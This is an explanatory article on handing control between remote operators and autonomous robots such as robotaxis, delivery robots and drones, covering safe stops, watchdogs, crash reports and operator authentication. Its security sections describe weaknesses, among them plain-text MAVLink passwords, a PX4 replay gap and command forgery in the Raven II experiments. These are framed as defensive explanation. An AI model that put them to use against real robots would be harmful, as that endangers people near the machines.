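# Returning control from a remote operator to an autonomous robot

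## What happens when a robot and a remote operator exchange control

Many robots that normally run themselves sometimes need help from a remote operator, a person who guides or drives a robot from another place. When a driverless taxi, a legged inspection robot or an uncrewed aircraft meets a problem its software cannot resolve, it sends a request over a communication link. The operator may take control and, once the problem is over, return it to the robot. This second transfer brings dangers that the first does not.

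A hypothetical small delivery robot is carrying groceries along a pavement when it reaches a builder's skip that blocks the pavement from wall to kerb. The only way round is down the kerb and along the edge of the road, but the robot's makers built it for pavements. A robot's operational design domain is the set of conditions its autonomy was designed for, including places, speeds and weather. The road is outside this robot's domain, so the robot stops.

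The robot brakes, holds its position and switches on a warning light. This is a safe state, which means a condition that the robot can reach and hold with its own equipment and in which the risk of harm is acceptably low. People who work on road vehicles use the term "minimal risk condition". *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a stable, stationary state that minimises the risk of a crash.

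An operator in another city accepts the request. Before she touches the controls, the system has to verify her identity and confirm that she is authorized to move this robot. It also has to determine the view age, the time since the robot's cameras captured the scene on her screen, because a road that looks empty in a picture several seconds old may no longer be empty.

If the checks pass, the handoff moves control from the robot's autonomy to the remote operator. She is now the control owner, the one person or program whose motion commands the robot accepts. A careful design grants her ownership as a numbered lease that the system can revoke and her console must keep renewing. If her connection fails, the lease expires and the robot stops accepting her commands.

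The operator steers the robot down the kerb, past the skip and up again. Control then moves from her to the robot's autonomy, a step called the handback. The autonomy may resume only after a set of tests, called the return conditions, have all passed. The return sequence is the series of steps from her last command to the moment when the robot drives unsupervised. Wolf and colleagues put a stretch of monitored driving near the end of their return sequence, so that the operator watches the vehicle drive itself before she disconnects.

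### Advice and driving

The operator in this story used remote driving, which means she directly commanded the robot's motion in real time. Remote assistance would have required less of her, because the operator only gives advice or approves a manoeuvre while the robot steers and brakes itself. For example, she could have drawn a path around the skip on a map and left the robot to follow it and respond to any cyclist who came along.

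Most companies that run automated vehicles in the United States say their remote operators can advise the vehicles but not drive them. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, put the same questions to seven of these companies, and their replies are the most direct public account of how they use remote operators. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, was one of them. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Gerardo Interiano (2026) wrote that the company's specialists can inform or advise a truck but cannot drive it, and that the truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so.

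Waymo, the robotaxi company, gave Markey an example of such an exchange. A remote assistant suggested a route to a stopped car, but the car waited because its software had detected a cyclist about to enter the proposed path. When the road cleared, the car backed up to make room, the assistant proposed merging again, and the car merged. No person steered the car at any point. The software tracked the cyclist before, during and after the exchange, and kept its own estimate of the car's position. Nothing in the car had to restart when the assistant moved on to another request.

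Remote assistance involves hardly any handback, because the robot keeps driving itself when the advice ends. In remote driving, the autonomy has given up the steering and brakes, and it has to restart and take them back in a situation the operator created. Its sensors may have kept running, but its last plan starts from a place the robot has since left, and its controllers may still hold values from before the stop.

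Advice from a remote assistant can cause harm even when the car's software stays in control. In a case that the National Transportation Safety Board investigated, a Waymo car's software relied on wrong information from a remote assistant and drove the car past a school bus that had its stop sign out. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, contrasts this case with the assurances all seven companies gave Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous suggestions.

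Some tools fall between the two categories. If a Waymo car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, next to the shoulder, a specially trained agent can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo does not count this as remote driving, and says nobody has used it outside training. Tesla's operators can send a "nudge", a short, slow move forwards or backwards. The name matters less than which program or person was controlling the wheels from moment to moment. The autonomy has little to recover if it was in control, but otherwise somebody has to bring it up to date.

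### Why the handback is a hazard of its own

At the handoff, the robot is usually standing still and a person has just begun paying attention to it. If the handoff fails, the delivery robot stays next to the skip, which is a nuisance but safe as long as it stopped somewhere safe. At the handback, the robot is about to move and the person is about to look away, so if it fails, the robot may set off on bad information with nobody watching.

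For example, the robot may be wrong about its position. It stopped in front of the skip and now stands several metres further on, perhaps facing another way. Its software may have followed the whole detour through the cameras and wheel sensors, or it may have lost track of its position when a wheel slipped off the kerb. Worse, the operator might return control while the robot is still in the road. Even with every sensor and program working, the autonomous software would then be driving somewhere its makers never intended it to drive, which is why the robot requested help in the first place.

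The robot's plan is also out of date. The robot computed its last path on the near side of the skip, so that path may start at a point behind it. Software that resumed this path could turn the robot around and send it back towards the obstacle. The rest of the street has changed too. A parked van has pulled out, and a child has come to stand by the front wheel.

The operator's console and the robot's software can also have different records of who is in control. Suppose the operator presses the button to return control, but the message is lost. She moves on to the next robot in her queue, while the first robot's software still lists her as the control owner and waits for her command. If the message arrives but the confirmation is lost, the robot sets off, and she thinks it is moving without permission and starts steering against it. A single control owner and a numbered lease are meant to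 prevent both problems. The robot can reject any command with an expired lease number and stay stopped if the lease has lapsed. These safeguards work only if the console and the robot use the same record.

It is hard to say how often such failures happen. Markey asked the companies to describe every crash, disengagement or near miss in which remote assistance played a part, and only Motional answered unequivocally, reporting none. Tesla's federal reports include collisions under remote driving, five of them by the second-hand count in UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, but those happened while the operator was in control, before any handback. The case for treating the handback as a separate hazard rests on how the systems work, since the accident data the companies have disclosed neither supports nor weakens it.

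### Practice in 2026: Waymo and Tesla

Waymo's agents answer requests from cars but do not watch them. Ryan McNamara, the company's global head of operations, told Markey in February 2026 that a car sends a request when it encounters something ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed. Waymo's system sends the request to an available agent certified for that type of task. Tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. An answer takes seconds, including transmission and the agent's thinking time. The car keeps driving meanwhile and usually resolves the question itself before the agent replies.

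Waymo has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Roughly half work in the United States, at centres in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines. The median one-way signal delay between a car and an agent is 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A separate Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions, police and towing. These figures are from February, and the staffing may well have changed as the mileage has grown. Waymo has since claimed more than 270 million driverless miles through July 2026, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*.

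Seventy people can serve thousands of cars because requests for help are normally spread throughout the day. In December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco caused many cars to request help at once. Thubron reports in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* that the surge overwhelmed the remote assistance system and that clusters of cars stood still at intersections. A robot that needs a person before it can leave its safe state must stay in that state until an operator is available.

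Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. Karen Steakley, a policy director at the company, described how this works in its Austin robotaxi service in a letter to Markey dated March 26, 2026. Operators in Austin and Palo Alto, California, connect to a car only when Tesla's software assigns them a case. They first try giving advice, changing the path or a waypoint, rebooting the system, or using the nudge. If these fail, an operator may drive the car directly for a limited time. The operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits its speed to 10 mph. Steakley wrote that remote driving is meant to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

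Before accepting commands, the system checks the connection quality and the vehicle's health. Steakley also wrote that direct input may begin only when the vehicle is stationary, which is stricter than the 2 mph she gave earlier in the same letter. She did not explain the difference. It could matter a little, because Wolf and colleagues require the car to be stationary before an operator steps in.

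In the letter, Steakley described how an operator takes control of a Tesla and what limits apply during that time. About returning control to the car, she wrote only that direct input is always limited in scope and duration. She did not say whether the car recomputes its position first, whether the operator has to watch it drive off, or what happens if the link fails halfway through the exchange. These questions are less pressing in California for now because Tesla's robotaxis there still carry safety drivers behind the wheel, as Understanding Robots reports.

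### What the companies do not disclose

None of the seven companies told Markey how often its operators step in. Aurora replied that the frequency varies. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, argued that the measure isn't standardised, so the numbers could mislead. Motional said that unusual static obstacles made up about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and make up about 6 percent now, but it did not say how many interactions there are. Waymo called its numbers trade secrets, and Tesla did not answer the question.

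Waymo also withheld its ratio of operators to vehicles, but its published figures imply roughly 43 cars in the fleet for every agent on duty. Seventy agents working around the clock supply some 42 million seconds of attention a week, and Waymo was providing over 400,000 trips a week, so an average trip can have used at most about 106 seconds of an agent's time. This limit is too loose to show how often agents and cars interact. If an interaction takes ten seconds, the average could be ten per trip or one per hundred trips.

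Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Wired that companies hide the numbers because disclosing them would show how far the vehicles are from real autonomy, according to Futurism. Waymo says a raw count of requests is close to meaningless because its cars resolve most of them alone. That is a fair point about requests, but Waymo could publish the number of times an agent's advice changed what a car did, which Markey also asked for, and it withheld that too.

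For the handback, the missing number matters much more at Tesla than at Waymo, because a Waymo request, however common, leaves the car in control of the steering. A handback occurs every time a Tesla operator takes direct control and the car later drives on by itself, so the number of takeovers nearly equals the number of times a handback could fail. Without that number, nobody outside the company can calculate a rate from a list of incidents. Electrek (2025) reported that Tesla was also lobbying in California against wider reporting requirements. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) has announced legislation that would impose wider requirements.

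In his last question, Markey asked Tesla for its internal policies on the limits of what an operator may do, escalation procedures, and failed or degraded connections. Any written rules Tesla has for how a car takes control back from a person would have appeared in its answer, but Tesla did not answer the question.

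## Stopping the robot safely before the operator acts

In the skip example, the delivery robot had already stopped when the operator accepted the request. It stopped using its own brakes and sensors, and would have done the same if nobody had answered.

Stopping the robot first gives the operator time to study the scene. If she took ten seconds to do this while the robot kept moving at walking pace, it would travel about 14 metres. Stopping also prevents conflicting commands, because a moving robot's planner sends new steering and speed commands many times a second, and the operator's commands could conflict with them. Most importantly, the robot can stop without a link to the operator, so it can stop even in a tunnel with no signal.

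German rules for autonomous vehicles put the stop first, as Wolf and colleagues do. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) cites an ordinance that requires a remote operator to assess the situation after the vehicle has carried out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a minimal risk condition.

A minimal risk condition is not always a safe state, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In the definitions that Brettin and colleagues adopt, a safe state poses no unreasonable risk, while a minimal risk condition may still carry more risk than people would accept. For example, a car that breaks down at night and stops in the middle lane of a motorway may have reached the lowest risk possible in that situation, but it is not in a safe state.

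### From the trigger to the handoff

The delivery robot stopped because its planner found no path that stayed on the pavement. A robot can also stop because a sensor fails, the rain is heavier than its design allows, or a person on board asks for help.

A robot can miss its trigger if it can't measure the relevant condition. Without a way to measure rainfall, for example, it may keep driving in a downpour it wasn't designed for, and no alarm will sound. A trigger set at a single value can also cause trouble. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a system designed for humidity below 90 percent, which repeatedly crosses that limit when the humidity hovers around it. The usual remedy is to set two values. The robot might stop at 90 percent and stay stopped until the humidity falls below 80.

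A vehicle can brake in a straight line with almost no information about its surroundings, so this manoeuvre still works when many sensors have failed. Pulling over to the kerb usually leaves the vehicle in a better place, but the software has to find the kerb and check that no cyclist is coming up on the inside.

The robot then has to confirm that it is stationary. Its wheels may have stopped turning while it slides down an icy slope, so it should check the wheel sensors against another source, such as a motion sensor or a camera, for about a second. The robot then applies the parking brake and notifies the operator. The message should include the reason for the stop and confirmation that the robot is stationary. If the robot sent the message earlier, an operator who responded quickly could take over while it was still moving.

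Until the handoff is complete, the robot should reject all motion commands, including those from its own planner. Otherwise, if a lorry removes a skip that was blocking the pavement while the operator is still logging in, the planner might start the robot moving just as she takes control. However, rejecting every command also prevents the robot from getting out of the way of a reversing van. Designers can allow a short escape move, but they have to make sure it ends before the operator's first command takes effect.

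### Safe states in different machines

Not every robot can simply stop and switch itself off. The table compares the usual choices.

| Machine | Usual safe state | What holds it there | If power fails suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car or delivery robot | Stationary, out of traffic if possible | Brakes | Stays in place if the parking brake works without power |
| Industrial arm | Motionless, with a safety controller monitoring the joints | Motors, with brakes in reserve | Brakes clamp the joints, but the gripper may drop its load |
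| Multirotor drone | Hovering, then landing | Rotors and battery | Falls |
| Four-legged robot | Sitting or lying down | The ground | Collapses if it was standing |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | Circling at a set height | Engine and wings | Glides down, wherever it happens to be |

Cutting the power with an emergency stop button is a sensible way to make a circular saw safe, but a poor way to stop a drone over a crowd or a legged robot halfway up a staircase. Engineers who design machinery therefore classify stops by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop brings the machine to rest and leaves the power on.

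An arm at monitored standstill is in a category 2 stop. Its motors hold the joints still, and a separate safety controller cuts the power if any joint starts to move. This lets the arm keep its exact position and its grip on a heavy part, which saves work when autonomous control resumes. A legged robot does better with a category 1 stop, in which it lowers itself to the ground before the motors switch off. The operator then has to make it stand up before she can drive it, and she should first check that nobody is kneeling beside it.

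Some safe states also last only a limited time. The delivery robot could wait all afternoon for an operator, but a hovering drone with twelve minutes of battery left, of which it needs four to land, can wait at most eight. If nobody has answered by then, it has to land by itself, so its makers need to plan for two safe states, hovering and landed, and the move between them.

### When the link fails during remote driving

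Once the operator is driving, the robot may need to stop again, this time without her help. It usually does this with a watchdog, a timer on the robot that restarts whenever a valid message arrives. If the timer runs out, the robot brakes.

Suppose a robot is travelling at 4.5 metres per second, or about 10 mph, which is Tesla's limit for remote driving. Its watchdog waits 0.5 seconds, and its brakes slow it by 3 metres per second every second (3 m/s²). The stopping distance is the distance covered during the wait plus the braking distance:

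distance = speed × wait + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

= 4.5 × 0.5 + 4.5² ÷ (2 × 3)

= 2.25 + 3.375, or about 5.6 metres.

The robot stops two seconds after the last message. With the same watchdog and brakes, it would need about 0.6 metres to stop from 2 mph (3.2 km/h) and about 93 metres from 80 km/h, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

The sum assumes that the speed stays constant during the wait. If the operator's last command was to accelerate and the robot keeps obeying it, the real distance is longer. Her view of the road was also slightly out of date when she sent that command, so an obstacle may be nearer than she believed.

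Cutting the watchdog timeout to 0.2 seconds shortens the robot's stopping distance by 1.35 metres, but the robot then also brakes whenever the network pauses for a third of a second. On a busy road, repeated needless stops could be more dangerous than the extra 1.35 metres.

In a series of papers, Diermeyer, Tang, Hoffmann and their co-authors proposed keeping a corridor ahead of the vehicle free of obstacles, long enough for the vehicle to stop in if the link fails. For the robot above, the corridor would be at least 5.6 metres long. This protects whatever is in front of the vehicle, but not a driver behind, who sees a car brake in the middle of the road for no visible reason. Brettin and colleagues describe an earlier paper in which several of them simulated this situation on an urban road, varying the braking rate and the following driver's reaction time. They report that straight-line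 braking can count as unsafe in this situation, under the simulation's assumptions.

Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, Spot, has a more flexible version of the watchdog called the Keepalive service. According to the *Spot Release Notes*, a client (any program that communicates with the robot) can register one or more policies, each with a list of actions that the robot carries out if the client fails to check in within a time it has chosen. Boston Dynamics took the service out of beta in version 4.1.0, and Spot, its tablet controller and the company's fleet software, Orbit, all use it.

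A design like this lets the robot respond in stages. An owner might want a legged robot to halt after one second without contact from the operator, sit down after thirty seconds and walk back to its dock after ten minutes. Halting too early does little harm, but walking off too early could take the robot away from an operator who was about to reconnect.

The same release notes describe a fault that can occur while the radio link is working. A client's clock may drift so far from the robot's clock that the robot starts rejecting the client's messages. The operator may still have a live picture, but if her check-ins are among the rejected messages, the robot will behave as if it had lost contact with her. A watchdog should therefore count the messages that the robot accepts, not all those it receives.

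The watchdog only stops the motion. Her right to command the robot ends when her lease expires, which a later section covers.

### Driving only where the robot can stop by itself

The hardest case for the watchdog is a link failure when the operator is most useful. Suppose a remote operator is driving a car through a construction site that its software cannot handle, and the link fails halfway. Only that software is left to drive the car, and it might brake hard in front of a lorry or steer towards the workers. Brettin and colleagues call this an undefined state, because nobody designed how the vehicle should behave in it.

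Companies mostly choose where to allow remote driving by measuring network performance. Brettin and colleagues argue that such measurements cannot give enough assurance, because the vehicle's maker does not control the network's masts or how many people use them. A second network connection helps but is not a guarantee. They propose letting an operator drive the vehicle only where it could reach an adequate minimal risk condition without a connection.

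This gives remote driving its own operational design domain, which can be larger than the autonomy's. In the paper's example, the autonomy can drive on a motorway with an 80 km/h limit in dry weather. The autonomy cannot drive in rain, but an operator may, because the vehicle has equipment that can stop it safely in rain. Nothing on board can cope with snow, so nobody may drive the vehicle in snow, however good the connection is. An authority could approve the vehicle for summer but not for winter.

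Under the proposal, the operator can return control only where the autonomy's domain and the remote-driving domain overlap, so she has to drive the car out of the construction site first.

The detour around the skip would probably fail this test. If the link broke while the delivery robot was at the edge of the road, it would stop in the path of traffic. Its makers would need to give it a way to get back to the kerb unaided, or forbid operators to take it off the pavement.

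One objection is that a system must recognise trenches, workers and temporary barriers to stop safely in a construction site, and a system that can do that might as well drive through. Brettin and colleagues concede much of this. They acknowledge that their emergency system would amount to Level 4 on the scale of SAE International, the engineering standards body, which means that it works within its domain with no human to fall back on. Companies often use remote operators to avoid building such a system.

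Still, finding a few clear metres to stop in is easier than getting through the site. The software has to avoid a worker with a flag, but it does not need to understand what the flag means. It is not yet known whether this difference is large enough to make the emergency system practical. The proposal is a preprint with a worked example and no experiments, so it does not show how much of today's remote driving could continue under the rule.

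One of the four authors works for Vay, a company that operates remotely driven cars. Vay could both lose and gain from the rule, which would restrict where such cars may go but spare their makers from having to prove that a mobile network meets automotive safety standards.

Existing rules require that the vehicle be able to stop, but mostly do not specify how well it must do so. EU Regulation 2022/1426, on automated driving systems, defines a minimal risk manoeuvre as one aimed at minimising risk in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition. Germany's ordinance on remotely driven vehicles, issued in July 2025, requires a function that performs such a manoeuvre but does not specify its design. The British guide BSI Flex 1886 is stricter, requiring enough self-driving ability on board to carry out the manoeuvre safely when the link degrades or fails. It also warns that stopping in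 a straight line is unlikely to be low-risk in many situations.

Published guidance also differs on which equipment should stop the robot. Brettin and colleagues want a separate system built only for stopping. ISO 23793-1, an international standard for these manoeuvres, treats the manoeuvre as a function within the automated driving system and explicitly rules out a dedicated system. A separate system has the advantage when the main software already can't handle the situation.

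### Tesla's crashes after a standstill

If stopping first were enough to make a handoff safe, handoffs from a standstill would rarely end in a collision. Tesla's crash reports offer a limited test of this. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and five of Tesla's reports concern cars that a remote operator was moving. Tesla wrote all of its crash descriptions itself and kept them confidential until May 2026.

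The first crash happened in Austin in July 2025. A robotaxi had stopped on the right side of a street and did not start again, so the safety monitor, the employee in the car, requested support. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (O'Kane, 2026) quotes Tesla's account that the operator "gradually increased vehicle speed", turned left across the street, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the speed as 8 mph, and Electrek lists a minor injury that did not need a hospital stay.

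In January 2026, also in Austin, a safety monitor asked for help with navigation. According to NHTSA (2026), the operator took over "when the ADS [automated driving system] was stopped" and drove straight on. The car hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, scraping its front left wing and tyre.

A third crash took place in Houston in May 2026. According to NHTSA (2026), the car had stopped on a dead-end residential road. It then went onto a grassy slope while an operator was helping it, and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

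Two more collisions followed in August, according to UA.News. In Dallas, a car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV. An operator drove it forward, and it touched the SUV at about 0.4 mph. In Austin, an operator was driving a car down an alley, between a utility pole and a dumpster, when it hit the dumpster at about 1 mph.

At least four of the five handoffs began from a stop. In each of those cases the stop worked, and the collision came after the operator had started to move the car. The operators could study the scene while the car was stationary, but Tesla's accounts omit how long they looked, what their cameras showed, how old the picture was and whether the link was working properly, so blaming any of these would be a guess. In Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, Fred Lambert names signal delay and limited awareness of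 the surroundings as dangers of remote driving. These are reasonable general concerns, but nothing in Tesla's accounts connects them to these crashes.

Lambert also observes that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision. That would be true however well the operators drove, because interventions that end without a crash do not produce crash reports.

All five collisions happened below Tesla's 10 mph limit, and the damage was slight. Designers need both a standstill to prevent trouble before the handoff and a low speed limit to make mistakes after it less harmful.

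The coded fields in these records are less reliable than the descriptions. For the January crash, Tesla entered "None" as the type of driver, although it wrote in the description that a remote operator was in control. Anyone who searched the database for remote drivers would have missed the crash. Tesla recorded both the January and the Houston cars as being within their operational design domain. If that is correct, the cars needed a person's help where their software was meant to manage alone. Brettin and colleagues doubt that a system that needs such help is within its domain.

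### When the stop itself does harm

A stop that is safe for one robot can be harmful when hundreds make it at once. In the San Francisco blackout, each stranded Waymo car was unlikely to hit anything, but together the cars blocked junctions when the city's traffic was already disrupted.

A queue builds quickly when many cars stop at once. If 700 cars stop at the same moment and 70 agents spend two minutes on each car, the agents work through them in ten rounds, and the last 70 cars wait 18 minutes before anyone looks at them. At five minutes per car, the last group would wait 45 minutes. Waymo gave 70 as the number of agents for its whole service two months after the blackout; the other figures are hypothetical.

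Hiring more agents shortens the queue, but hiring enough for the worst day would leave most of them idle on other days. It is probably better to design the cars to need less help when a situation affects them all, and to stop where they can wait without blocking anyone, such as before an intersection rather than inside it.

Moving to a better place can also be dangerous. In October 2023, also in San Francisco, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then began pulling the car over to the side of the road, as a car normally should after a minor collision, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

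The car had been stationary, and staying there would have been far better than pulling over to the kerb. The pullover was a routine for getting out of traffic, and the software carried it out without recognising that a person was underneath the car. Brettin and colleagues argue that a manoeuvre performed without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to end well. After any contact with a person, a robot should hold still by default until someone has checked around and beneath it.

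Ordinary pullovers can also go wrong, though less seriously. In another of the Tesla reports that Alvarez collects, a robotaxi punctured a tyre on uneven pavement in January 2026, slowed to pull over, and hit the corner of a kerb with the same tyre. No remote operator was involved.

### Handing over control in motion

A robot that can predict it will need help could avoid these problems by handing over control without stopping. A car that detects a construction site half a kilometre ahead could call an operator early and pass control to her while moving, so nobody behind would have to brake. On a fast road with no shoulder, that could well be safer than stopping. A fixed-wing aircraft has to hand over control in flight because it cannot stop in the air.

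An operator who takes over a moving car doesn't get the time that a standstill would have given her to understand the scene. At 80 km/h, the car travels 222 metres in the ten seconds she might need. Her controls also have to match the car's. If the car is halfway round a bend and the steering wheel on her desk is pointing straight ahead, the car will stop following the bend when control switches to her.

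Brettin and colleagues' scheme includes a planned takeover at the edge of the autonomy's domain, but they do not test one. They also cite a classification of control transitions by Correa-Jullian and colleagues, which covers changes of control in normal operation but not link loss. A plan for handing over control while the robot is moving must cover both, because the link may fail during the exchange. The robotaxi services described earlier provide little evidence about such handoffs, since Tesla's operators take over at a near standstill and Waymo's do not drive.

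A cautious version does not have to wait for that research. The car can offer control while it is still inside its own domain, where its software can stop it, and keep driving until the operator confirms that she has taken over. At 80 km/h, with braking of 3 m/s², the car needs 82 metres to stop. If she has not confirmed by the time the car is that close to the construction site, it brakes, and she can take over from a standstill.

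## Checking who the operator is

A robot that waits for an operator's confirmation before giving up control must verify who sent the confirmation. If it accepts a forged one, it will also accept the driving commands that follow.

When the delivery robot calls for help at the skip, the system must establish four things: who is asking for control, which console she is using, which robot she wants out of perhaps hundreds in the fleet, and what she may do with it now. The console matters because a thief could type a correct password on a stolen laptop. Her permissions matter because she might be allowed to suggest routes but not to drive, or her shift might have ended an hour ago. Checking that a person or device is genuine is called authentication, and checking what they may do is called authorisation.

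A valid login can confirm who a person is without confirming which robots they may control. In early 2026, a software engineer named Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. According to Fortune (2026), he extracted the security token meant to prove he owned that one vacuum, and DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could view live camera feeds, switch on microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes. He reported the flaw instead of exploiting it.

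Azdoufal's token was genuine. According to DroneXL (2026), the fault was that the server relaying messages to and from the vacuums had no list of which accounts could reach which machines. DJI replied that it had always encrypted the traffic. That was true but did not help, because encryption protects messages on their way to the server, and Azdoufal's program was logged in to the server. DroneDJ (2026) reports that DJI also says its own review found the problem in late January, before outside researchers reported it.

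Pudu, which makes robots that carry food in restaurants, had a similar flaw. *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* (BobDaHacker, 2025) reports that Pudu's servers checked whether a token was valid but not whether its holder was allowed to control the robot. Anyone with a valid token could send another restaurant's robot somewhere else or change its settings. Pudu has since fixed the flaw. The post first accused Pudu of ignoring warnings, but a later correction says the first emails never reached the company.

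### From login to first command

A sound check settles all four points before the robot moves. Designs differ in detail, but a typical one would work as follows.

The operator logs in with a password and a small hardware key. The key contains a secret that never leaves it, and proves it has the secret by answering a fresh challenge from the control centre. If she types her password into a fake login page, the thief still lacks the key. Her console stores its own secret in a chip, so the control centre can tell it from other computers.

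The control centre then checks whether the operator is on shift, whether she has trained on this type of robot and whether this request is hers to answer. If all three are true, it issues a permit, a short digital document that lists her name, her console, the robot, the actions she may take and the time the permit expires. The centre signs the permit with a private key that only it holds. Each robot stores the matching public key, which lets it check the centre's signatures but not produce them.

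Next, the robot sends the console a random number that it has never used before, and the console must include this number in its signed reply. A recording of an earlier exchange would contain the wrong number. The console and the robot then agree on a session key, a secret that they use only for this handoff and discard when the permit expires, so a thief who copies it can use it for a few minutes at most.

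From then on, every command carries a counter and a code, usually called a signature, computed from the command, the counter and the session key. Suppose command 412 tells the robot to move forward at 1 metre per second. An attacker who changes the speed or the counter can't compute the matching code. If he records the command and resends it unchanged, the robot rejects it because, having accepted command 412, it takes only higher numbers.

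The robot has to check the code before it updates its counter. Otherwise a forged message numbered nine million would fail the check but still raise the counter, and the robot would then reject the real operator's lower-numbered messages.

A counter also won't reveal a delay. An attacker who holds back every command for five seconds and then passes them on in order breaks none of these rules, so the robot needs a limit on how old a command may be. Enforcing that limit requires the robot's and console's clocks to agree. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* says that a program logged in to Spot must still synchronise its clock with the robot's and acquire a lease before it can command any movement.

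### What the robot checks for itself

The robot can verify a good deal about the operator by itself, but it has to rely on the control centre to confirm that she passed her training course.

| Check | Who should make it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's login, training and shift | Control centre | The robot has no staff records |
| Identity of the console | Control centre, with proof to the robot | The centre knows which consoles it owns |
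| Permit's signature and expiry time | Robot | A faulty server could pass on a forged or old permit |
| Whether the permit names this robot | Robot | A server may forget to check |
| Code, counter and age of each command | Robot | Someone between console and robot could interfere |
| Limits on speed and area | Robot | They should hold even if an attacker controls the centre |

Pudu's flaw shows why a robot should check that a permit contains its own serial number. If the robot obeys whatever the company's server sends, one missing check on that server exposes the whole fleet. With its own check, the robot would still reject commands that arrive without a matching permit.

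None of this helps if an attacker takes over the control centre and issues permits with genuine signatures. The only protection left is then the limits built into the robot. A 10 mph cap like Tesla's is useful here too, if the car enforces it and nobody can lift it remotely.

Each check the robot runs also adds a way for it to refuse the right person. Its clock may be wrong, or its copy of the centre's public key may be out of date. A mistaken refusal delays a robot parked on a pavement, but it could force a hovering drone to land.

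### MAVLink's password and its message signatures

Many small drones communicate with their ground stations through a message format called MAVLink. MAVLink's common message set still includes an older message, CHANGE_OPERATOR_CONTROL, which a ground station sends to request control of an aircraft. The message carries a password of up to 25 characters and a version number. In version 0, the ground station sends the password as plain text; the other version numbers are reserved for encrypted forms that have yet to be defined. Anyone listening to an unencrypted radio link can therefore read the password and use it.

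Under the specification, a ground station should try the safest form first and move down a level whenever the aircraft replies that it doesn't support that form. This helps old and new equipment work together, but an attacker who could forge those replies might make the ground station fall back to plain text. The password also covers only the request, and doesn't identify the person making it or the sender of the next command.

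MAVLink 2 added signatures for individual messages. As MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes, both ends store the same 32-byte secret key. The sender joins the key to the message, the number of the radio link and a timestamp, and runs the result through SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a number of fixed length:

signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(secret key + message + link number + timestamp)

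A forger without the key has one chance in 2⁴⁸, or about 281 trillion, of guessing a given signature. Making that many guesses at a thousand a second would take almost 9,000 years.

The timestamp also serves as the counter. It counts time in units of 10 microseconds since the start of 2015 and must increase with every message. The aircraft discards a message if its timestamp is older than the previous one in the same stream, or more than a minute behind the aircraft's own time. To prevent the lockout described above, the aircraft must never move its clock forward because of an incorrectly signed message. MAVLink's *C Message Signing (mavgen)* adds that all channels should share one record of past timestamps, so that nobody can record a command on one channel and replay it on another.

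A robot moving at 4.5 metres per second covers 270 metres within the one-minute limit, so anyone who uses these signatures for remote driving should add a much shorter limit.

The signature proves only that the sender has the key. It doesn't identify which keyholder sent the message or restrict what that person may do. If a company loads the same key into every console and aircraft, anyone who steals one laptop that holds the key can command the whole fleet.

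Signing is also off by default in PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. Turning on the setting has no effect until the owner loads a key, according to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, so an aircraft whose owner forgets that step accepts every message. Even with signing on, PX4 accepts a few types of unsigned message, including collision warnings, because the devices that send them may not support signing.

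Replay protection in PX4 has a gap after a restart. The autopilot saves its latest timestamp when it shuts down properly, but most people power off a drone by pulling out the battery. The saved timestamp then typically dates from the day the owner set the key. Until the aircraft gets the correct time again, it could accept an old recorded command as new. A new session key for each flight would close this gap, because old recordings would be signed with a different key.

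### The Raven II experiments

Developers sometimes leave out message signing because of the computing time it needs. *To Make a Robot Secure* (Bonaci, Herron and colleagues, 2015) describes an early test of what happens without it and how much computing the protection requires. The researchers attacked the Raven II, a two-armed research robot that a surgeon operates over a network. They connected the surgeon's console to the robot through a network hub and added an attacking computer. Twenty engineering students used the robot's graspers to move three rubber blocks across a pegboard, a simplified version of a standard surgical exercise.

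The attackers took over the robot completely. Commands did not need a signature, so the robot accepted any correctly formatted command from any computer. Sequence numbers made the takeover easier because the robot used them to identify the newest commands, and forged commands with higher numbers displaced the surgeon's.

Participants coped better when the attackers altered the surgeon's commands on the way to the robot. Four of the five who rated this attack apparently noticed it, and participants adjusted within about a second and a half, even when the attackers inverted the movements of both arms. Random combinations of changes still made some participants drop blocks or trigger the emergency stop.

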